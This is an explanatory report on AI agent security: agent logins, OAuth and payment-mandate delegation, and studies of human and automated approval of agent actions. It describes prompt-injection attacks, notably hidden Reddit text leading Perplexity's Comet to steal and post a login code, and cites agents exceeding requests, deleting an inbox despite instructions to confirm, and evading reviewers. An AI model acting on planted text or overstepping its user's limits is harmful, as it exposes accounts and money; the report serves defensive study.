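A code sent by email is weak evidence that the account holder is present if the agent can open the mailbox. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed this with Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent.

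In one demonstration, the user opened a Reddit post and asked Comet to summarise it. One of the comments contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed without any further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and requested a login code. The user was already logged in to Gmail, so Comet could open the mailbox and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

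The code was genuine and went to the right mailbox, but the login relied on that mailbox being separate from the browser session that requested the code, and Comet had access to both. The code was also not really a second factor, since the email address and code were enough to log in.

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day found it incomplete. The flaw appeared to be patched by 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added that further testing showed Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible in one product at that time, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed now.

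Brave's recommendations included requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email, and keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. An agent that is only summarising a Reddit thread doesn't need access to a logged-in mailbox. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI adopted several of the recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas.

NIST bans sending login codes by email, partly because a password may be all that protects the mailbox. The ban would have ruled out the login that Brave attacked. But it doesn't cover account recovery codes, so an agent with access to the mailbox could still receive those from a service that follows NIST's rules.

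Comet could not have read a code texted to a phone unless the message also appeared in a browser or app it could read. Signing in with a passkey involves no code, so Comet would have had none to post.

### Keeping the person in the login

There are three main ways to let an agent work in an account while the person keeps control of the login.

**Approval on a separate device.** The agent opens the login page, and the user approves the login on a phone or security key that the agent can't operate. This approval is the best evidence that the account holder is present, particularly if it requires a PIN or fingerprint. Products designed for agents are starting to appear. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for agents.

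Frequent access requests would make a user's approval weaker evidence that they considered the request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, compares agents' repeated access requests with the floods of login requests that attackers send, because both lead users to approve without thinking.

An agent can hand the browser back to the user at the login page, then carry on in the open session once the user has logged in. The model doesn't receive the password as long as the product stops sending it the page while the user types. This handoff is harder when the browser runs on a company's server, because security keys connect over USB, Bluetooth or NFC, which all have a short range. The product would need some way to relay the exchange from the user's own device. After login, the site goes back to relying on a session cookie.

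The user should also avoid pasting a code into the chat, because the model can then read and repeat it. NIST notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task but includes a warning against requesting sensitive data this way.

**A password manager can fill in a credential without showing it to the model.** When the agent requests a login, the manager checks that the page's address matches the one saved with the password, fills in the form, and returns only whether the login worked. Planted text can't make the model reveal a password it never received, and the address check gives the password some of a passkey's protection against imitation sites.

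The password also has to stay hidden from the model after the manager fills it in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents can read the text behind the dots in a password field. If a product fills in a password out of the model's sight but then sends the model the contents of the form, the model can still read the password. Even when the password stays hidden, filling it in doesn't show that the account holder is present unless the manager asks for a PIN or fingerprint each time.

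The evidence for hidden filling comes mostly from companies that sell it. In a statement published by FIDO Alliance (2026), the password manager company Dashlane says it lets agents use passkeys without exposing sensitive data, partly through confidential computing, which protects data while a server processes it. The statement includes no test results. Meta has made a similar claim about stored logins in its Muse assistant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied password fields independently, but they tested what agents could read, not whether any password manager could prevent it.

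1Password gave the models it tested direct access to a simulated vault, so its results show the danger of letting a model handle passwords, not whether hiding passwords from the model is safe. In February 2026, Meller wrote that model makers and credential providers both had more work to do before the company would consider it safe for agents to sign in.

### What survives in each factor

The table assumes that an agent is operating the browser and has to log in. If the agent starts in a session that is already logged in, it skips all of these checks.

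| Factor | Tied to the right site | Possession | Presence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | No, unless a password manager checks the address | Not tested | No | No |
| Code sent by email | No | Shows only access to the mailbox, which the agent may have | No | No |
| Code on a phone | No | Holds if the agent can't read the phone's codes | Holds if a person has to pass on the code | No |
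| Push approval with a transferred number | No | Holds if the agent can't operate the phone | Holds on the same condition | Agreement to log in, at most |
| Passkey with a presence test | Yes | Holds for the original device or a synced copy | Holds if the agent can't operate the authenticator | No |
| Passkey with a PIN or fingerprint on a separate device | Yes | Holds for the original device or a synced copy | Holds at the moment of login | Agreement to log in, at most |

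Only the site binding of passkeys holds regardless of how the user has set up the agent. A login can prove the customer's possession and presence only if the agent can't reach the authenticator, and the shop usually can't check this. No login factor shows that the customer wanted what the agent did after logging in.

### Work on logins for agents

In all these arrangements, the agent logs in as the user. NIST reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, which leaves no reliable record of who did what. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to those of the person or system operating it. Companies can already do much of this for their own agents with existing standards, such as those for tokens with limited scope, but consumer sites have less control over the agents that visit them.

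In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance set up a working group on authentication for agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, users should be able to let an agent sign in for them without giving it their raw credentials, see what it has done, and withdraw its access. The group also wants a clear boundary between actions that a user starts and those that an agent starts. WebAuthn's presence and verification flags can't mark that boundary, because neither indicates whether an agent is involved. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on authenticators for agents as still in its early phases.

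NIST's own project is still consulting. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February what would count as strong authentication for an agent and how to link its identity to a human's when a person has to approve something. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and is inviting more (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

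The project will start with agents inside companies. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the project's first guidance won't cover how a shop should treat an agent that presents a customer's password.

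## How can a person give an agent limited authority to log in or pay?

A person can delegate authority by giving an agent its own credential, valid only for certain actions, amounts or shops and for a limited time. The usual alternative is to let the agent work in the person's logged-in session, where it can do nearly everything the person can. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, already provides limited credentials for accounts. Google, Visa and Mastercard are building similar ones for payments. Ordinary code can enforce the limits, but it can't check whether the agent bought the right thing.

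### How OAuth limits access

Suppose a laptop shop lets agents read a customer's past orders through a programming interface. With OAuth, the customer grants access as follows:

1. The agent's software opens the shop's login page in the customer's browser and lists the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. The customer logs in to the shop directly, so the agent never needs the password.
3. The shop displays a consent screen with the software's name and the scopes, and the customer agrees.
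4. The shop sends back a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to each request it makes.
6. When the token expires, the software can use a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one, until the customer or the shop revokes the access.

If *S* is the set of actions that the scopes cover, the shop allows action *a* at time *t* only when

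*a* ∈ *S* and *t* < *expiry time*

and the token has not been revoked. A token for reading orders can't place one, whatever text the agent has read. The customer can also withdraw the agent's access without changing a password. Revocation can take a while to work, though, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token already issued may work until it expires.

OAuth helps only if the site offers an interface that supports it. An agent that clicks through the site's ordinary pages still uses the customer's session. OAuth scopes are also usually too broad for shopping, since permission to place orders rarely includes a price limit.

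### Consent that assumes a reader

The consent screen works only if the account holder reads it. An agent that operates the account holder's logged-in browser may be able to click "Allow" itself. In Hossen's tests, planted text led agents to approve a third party's request for access to the user's account. The shop would correctly enforce the scopes of such a grant, even though the account holder had never agreed to them.

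According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth also assumes that a person is available to consent when software asks for access, and that authority passes only once, from one application to one service. An agent may find out hours after getting consent that it needs another permission. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a permanent key with broad access, and either one makes it hard to tell later who did what.

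An ordinary token may identify the customer and the registered application, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent initiated the action. Xu and colleagues point out that a person, a simple script and an agent can all hold identical OAuth tokens.

### Recording both the user and the agent

A token can name both parties. An existing OAuth standard, Token Exchange, has a field called `act`, for "actor", which a shop could use like this:

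```json
{
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-17" },
  "scope": "orders:read"
}
```

The first line identifies the customer whose authority the token carries, and the second identifies the agent using it. The shop can then log both, or refuse the agent without locking out the customer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) is a research proposal to extend OpenID Connect, which adds information about the logged-in user to OAuth, to cover agents. It also suggests letting users set rules in one place for all their agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in a report for the OpenID Foundation, which is responsible for OpenID Connect, but it is not a technical standard.

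More detailed designs have appeared as drafts at the IETF. A draft lasts at most six months unless its authors replace it, and none of these is a finished standard:

- Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would name the agent in the request for consent and make it prove its identity before receiving a token. Their IETF draft also records the path from user to agent in the token. It expired in February 2026.
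- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, would make the `act` field work consistently across several kinds of token. That version was due to expire on 1 November.
- Raut, in *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, would carry the agent's identity through all the services that help to complete a request. That version was due to expire on 13 October.
- Kasselman (2026), in *AI-Auth*, uses OAuth for delegation and treats access that a user delegates separately from access an agent obtains for itself. The draft runs until January 2027.
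- Xue (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combines existing OAuth extensions with evidence of the user's consent and support for chains of agents. Xue submitted it in July.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, would identify the particular copy of an agent and tie each token to one service and one holder. The draft, which runs until March 2027, reuses existing fields, which could make it easier to adopt.

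Chains of agents are the hardest case. If a shopping agent *A* hires a price-comparison agent *B*, which uses a third agent *C*, their permissions should only ever shrink:

*S*(*C*) ⊆ *S*(*B*) ⊆ *S*(*A*)

According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the original person.

### What card payment expected of the buyer

Online card payment was designed for a buyer who sees the total, recognises the shop and clicks to confirm. The bank sometimes also asks the buyer to authenticate, for example in its app. If an agent enters a stored card number, the shop and the bank receive the usual details but can't tell whether the customer saw the total.

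Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the click with signed records called mandates. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch in 2025. The first version had three mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which authorises one exact order.

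### Paying with the user present

AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase with the user present. In simplified form:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the order.
2. The agent prepares the two closed mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model.
3. The user checks the order there and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the mandates.
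4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the order it signed, and its payment processor checks the token before taking the money.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed order:

*h* = *H*(*signed order*)

If anyone changes the price or the product after the user approves, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. The bank can still ask the user to authenticate.

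### Paying while the user is away

Version 0.2 added purchases with nobody present. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited tickets as soon as they go on sale. The user approves open mandates, which contain limits and the agent's public key, and then leaves. Once the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key. The shop and the payment companies accept the order *o* only if it meets every limit that they are responsible for checking:

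*c*₁(*o*) ∧ *c*₂(*o*) ∧ … ∧ *c*ₙ(*o*)

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to check the limits a person sets, such as a maximum price. Text on a web page therefore can't make that code raise the maximum. The limits still hold when an agent is the operator, provided the companies carry out the checks.

However, the agent also drafts the limits. If it writes $9,000 instead of $900 and the user approves without reading, later checks will enforce the wrong number. AP2's design has the agent repeat the request back to the user before they approve it, but this also relies on the user paying attention.

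AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign in place of the user, with the company's own key, after obtaining the user's consent. The signature is then the company's statement that the user agreed. The same company can also run the trusted surface, so in a dispute it might be vouching for its own product.

### A laptop under $900 by Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one laptop for less than $900 from either of two named shops by Friday, 11 December 2026. The limits in the open Payment Mandate could look like this:

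```json
{
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD",
      "max": 89999
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [
        { "id": "shop_1", "name": "Laptops Example" },
        { "id": "shop_2", "name": "Computers Example" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_after": "2026-12-11T23:59:59Z"
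    }
  ]
}
```

AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so 89,999 means $899.99, but one of the page's examples gives 100.50. Programs that interpret the field differently could apply limits that differ by a factor of 100.

None of these limits restricts the purchase to a laptop. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the Checkout Mandate can restrict the product with a list of acceptable product numbers and a quantity, but the agent will probably be the one that turns "a laptop" into that list. The table shows which mistakes each set of limits would stop.

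| What the agent tries to buy | Payment limits only | Payment limits and a product list |
|---|---|---|
| A listed laptop for $950 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A listed laptop for $850 from a third shop | Blocked | Blocked |
| A listed laptop for $850 on Saturday | Blocked | Blocked |
| Three tablets at $290 each, $870 in total | Permitted | Blocked |
| An unlisted laptop for $880 | Permitted | Blocked |
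| A listed laptop for $880 that the other named shop sells for $700 | Permitted | Permitted |
| A listed laptop for $850 that can't run the user's software | Permitted | Permitted |
| Two listed laptops at $850 each, in separate orders | Depends on records of earlier use | Depends on records of earlier use |

The shop has to check the product list because the payment companies don't receive the Checkout Mandate, which goes to the shop. If the shop skips this check, the order for the three tablets could go through with a valid payment.

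For the last row, AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous order was rejected. But that rule applies to the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. For the limit to be dependable, the payment company must record each use and refuse the second. Otherwise, *n* orders could cost the user up to *n* × $899.99. For mandates that allow repeated purchases, AP2 has a separate budget limit and requires the checker to keep a running total.

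The user pays $180 more than necessary for the $880 laptop, yet nobody has broken a rule. Mastercard describes a viral video in which someone manipulated an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A $900 limit alone would not have stopped that, but a limit suited to groceries would have. A user's wishes can also be hard to turn into limits. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* includes a sample request for running shoes that cost under $150 and have positive ratings. Code can check the price, but somebody has to decide which ratings to trust.

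### How Visa and Mastercard limit agents

The card networks replace the card number with a token, a substitute that works only under certain conditions. In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the token works only for one agent acting for one customer. The customer approves a purchase instruction with a passkey, and the agent then requests payment details for a particular amount and shop. Visa checks that request against the instruction, then checks the shop's charge against the request. If the agent requests $850 for a laptop and the shop tries to charge $950, the second check should fail.

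Customers can also set spending limits, types of shop or approval prompts in advance, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Mastercard offers "agentic tokens" that can carry limits on individual transactions, along with a record that shops can use in disputes.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2. It creates a tamper-proof record of what the user authorised. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that, when the customer is present, the record confirms that they approved the basket and the purchase. When the agent acts alone, the record gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask the customer again.

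| | AP2 | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Mastercard Verifiable Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prove authority for an order and its payment | Restrict a card token to approved purchases | Record what the customer authorised |
| Change for the shop | Sign orders and check mandates | Can accept payment details in an ordinary checkout form | Can use the record to decide whether to ask the customer |
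| Who can take part | Anyone who implements the open protocol | Companies that Visa approves, with registered agents | Anyone who implements the open specification |
| Status | Version 0.2; donated to the FIDO Alliance | In development and deployment | Specification and first code published in March 2026; contributed to the FIDO Alliance |

Visa's approach should be easier to introduce because it lets an agent type the payment details into a shop's existing form. A shop that accepts payment this way doesn't check the basket against anything the customer signed, so protection depends mostly on Visa's checks on the amount and merchant. Shops that want to recognise agents can use Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents sign their requests (Visa, 2025). Visa also decides which agents can use its scheme. This may keep out fraudulent operators, but it gives the company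 considerable control over the market.

The schemes may converge. A FIDO Alliance group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common payment specifications. Mastercard has also designed Verifiable Intent to work with other payment networks.

### What security researchers found in 2026

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rates eight as high risk in at least one of the five ways it identifies to deploy the protocol. AP2 protects an order after it is signed, but an attacker may be able to influence the product information, tool results or messages that the agent uses beforehand. The user or the agent could then validly sign an order that the user never intended.

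No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats, along with countermeasures. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against real services.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for gaps in the rules themselves. They modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, software that searches for sequences of messages that break a stated property. Many of the properties had this form:

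*Effect*(*γ*) at time *i* ⇒ *Requirement*(*γ*) at some time *j* < *i*

Here *γ* is the transaction, including its parties and terms. For example, if a shop delivers a laptop, somebody must already have paid for that same laptop. A transaction can go wrong even if each step is valid by itself, such as when two parties attach the same payment to different orders.

Across the four protocols, Jiang and colleagues reproduced 46 known or calibration cases and found 40 undocumented inconsistencies, for a total of 86. The inconsistencies are gaps in models of the specifications, not observed thefts. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with working code or other practical tests. For each violation they kept, they added the missing rule to the model and verified that it restored the violated property. Gaps of this kind can therefore be repaired, but an extra signature would not show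 that a user wanted a different laptop.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the shop, the card issuer and the payment processor among those who could be accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken purchase. The mandates and receipts provide evidence but don't determine who is accountable. The specification doesn't cover dispute resolution or how long companies must keep records.

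The records would be most useful when someone had broken a limit. For example, if the company that holds the user's card details issued a payment token for a $950 order under a $900 Payment Mandate, the records would show that it should have refused. They would be less useful if a planted instruction led the agent to buy an unsuitable laptop for $850, because every signature would be valid and the purchase would be within the limits.

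Existing payment law doesn't fit these purchases neatly. The EU's technical rules on strong customer authentication, which took effect in 2019, generally require that an online payer know the amount and the payee, and that the authentication be specific to both. A user who approves an open mandate knows only a maximum amount and a list of possible shops. The bank could ask the user to authenticate again once the agent has chosen, but the user would have to be available.

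In the United States, Regulation E limits customers' losses from unauthorised debit card payments and transfers. It generally doesn't protect a customer who gave another person the means to pay, unless the customer had told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. It is unclear how this exception applies to software. A bank might argue that the agent was the customer's own tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet under hacking law, and that the customer therefore made the payment. The customer might reply that a stranger initiated it through a planted instruction. A valid mandate would probably help the bank, because an agent signs an order in the same way whether or not it has been misled.

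## Does a person's approval still control what an agent does?

An approval prompt still makes an agent wait, but the person answering it often lets a harmful action through. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. People did better in two smaller independent studies, but with ordinary prompts they still approved 40 to 55 per cent of the requests that exceeded or broke the user's instructions.

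### What a prompt needs from the person

Designers usually add an approval prompt when other boundaries can't determine whether an action is safe, as in SOPGuard and SPIDES. The software around the model holds the action until the user answers, so the pause doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Telling an agent in the chat to ask first is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

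An enforced pause protects the user only if they pay attention to the prompt, understand what the action will do, and can realistically refuse.

A user can read every word of an approval prompt and still not understand what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and some steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

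Prompts for commands have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a command that runs a script authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough.

Refusing an action also stops the agent and leaves the user to work out what it should do instead. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Refusing one command may also leave the agent free to try another way to get the same result, and the study recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

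People approved requests without reading them long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study of Android by Felt and colleagues, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. An agent can produce more such requests in an afternoon than a phone owner would see in months.

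### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which in manual mode asks for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

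The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases. Anthropic then compared their answers with those of auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The published counts imply the following overlap.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The human testers added very little. Requiring both the tester and the reviewer to approve a command would have stopped 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the reviewer alone.

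Testers also became less careful as the prompts accumulated, a decline known as approval fatigue. They blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, since they missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session. Showing them fewer prompts might therefore have prevented the decline without making them good at the task.

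Alongside the experiment, Anthropic published figures from ordinary use of Claude Code. Users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic also found that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

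### How far the findings reach

The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence that people approve without looking, because nearly all the prompts are probably harmless. Suppose users approve every harmless request. If a share *d* of requests is dangerous and users catch a share *b* of those, their overall approval rate is

1 − *db*

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, users who catch every dangerous request approve 99.9 per cent of requests, and users who catch none approve 100 per cent. Both careful and careless users would therefore have high approval rates.

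The rejected plans don't prove that people read plans more carefully, either. A developer may reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, and Claude Code users ask for changes by declining the plan and continuing to plan. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to review one. The 39 per cent does show that users will say no when asked about something they have a view on.

The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose own database was at risk might have looked harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The figures for early and late prompts are also harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. The testers who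 had answered 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with.

Anthropic also sells the product it defends in the study, and it chose the commands. It did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own use. This suggests that the reviewer in the experiment did not block everything.

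The same tests included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and the reviewer missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of the cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught them. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action.

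Even so, real developers would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the reviewer's 89 per cent. Automated review probably beats the way most people click through prompts, but it is still unclear whether it beats a careful expert who knows the project.

### Why the flagged sessions are weaker evidence

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

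Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Those who approved each action by hand may have been doing riskier work, which would have led to more accidents in either mode. They may also have been less experienced.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share of its flagged sessions would fall even if harmful sessions were just as common. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each group or the share of all sessions that were flagged, so readers can't convert the 6.3 and 2.4 per cent into a risk per session. The result is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

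### What independent studies found

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
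| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last kind of prompt would tell the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether arranging them helped further, because after adjustment the difference between the last two prompts could have been anywhere from 20 points in favour of the new design to 4 points against it. The two prompts did equally well on violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

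Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they had only 12 decisions to make, and reviewing was their whole task. Half the requests were also harmful, and people look harder for something they keep finding. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they would be in normal use.

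In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| | User approves every action | A model decides which actions need approval | User sets rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
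| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model in this study never blocked anything. It sent all seven excess actions to the user, so people made the final decision in both groups, and the first two columns don't show that human review is better than automated review. Fewer prompts don't seem to automatically make people stricter, since participants with ten prompts approved 46 per cent of the excess actions, compared with 40 per cent for those with 18. A session lasting a few minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

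Rules set beforehand did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding. Each of the 35 people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Only ten people chose "never" for private data, though it would have blocked every excess action of that kind without hindering the task.

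Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well welcome. Approving an unrequested phone call is very different from approving a command that destroys data, so Yan's rates and Anthropic's can't be compared directly.

People are also poor at noticing when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed, although three-quarters had said they were confident they could spot AI risks. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were quick to check.

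A clearer display of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make people's judgments of it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three food items in a basket, when the basket held only two. A shopper could make the same mistake if an approval prompt repeated the agent's own account of an order.

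### Handing the approval to a second model

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the reviewing model. According to the current documentation from Anthropic, an action goes through these steps in order:

1. Fixed rules come first. The user or their organisation can always block certain actions or always require a prompt for them.
2. Claude Code lets through most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
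3. The reviewer judges most of the rest. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, affect systems it doesn't recognise, or appear to come from hostile text.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts it.

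In the March design, the reviewer worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check erred on the side of blocking and stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The model then reasoned more carefully about the blocked actions, which cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but let a few more dangerous actions through.

The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Planted text therefore couldn't reach it directly, and the agent couldn't argue for its own plan. Like Chrome's critic, the reviewer may still approve a harmful action that looks relevant to the request. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, found attacks that the reviewer missed, but the reviewer missed fewer after Anthropic strengthened it. By the standard used for other boundaries, automated review only partly holds, because the outcome depends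 on a model's judgement.

Fixed rules hold more firmly than limits a user states in the chat. The reviewer will enforce a stated limit, such as waiting for a review before deploying, but it finds that limit by rereading the conversation each time. The limit can therefore disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

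In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer model detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history. The documentation now requires an approval given in the chat to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and each approval normally covers only one action.

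Hossain and colleagues tested a different kind of automatic check, which records where each file's contents came from and compares that record with the user's limits. When it blocked every violation and every unclear case, two small open models carried out harmful actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attack runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. The results independently support taking routine decisions away from the user, but the check had a complete record of the agent's actions and clear limits to apply. In a test with part of the record missing, blocking the unclear cases reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent.

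Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. On 22 October, the company said most of its Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when someone uses them interactively in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can switch back to manual approval, and organisations can turn auto mode off. Many people will have stopped approving each action without choosing to.

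### Which decisions to leave with people

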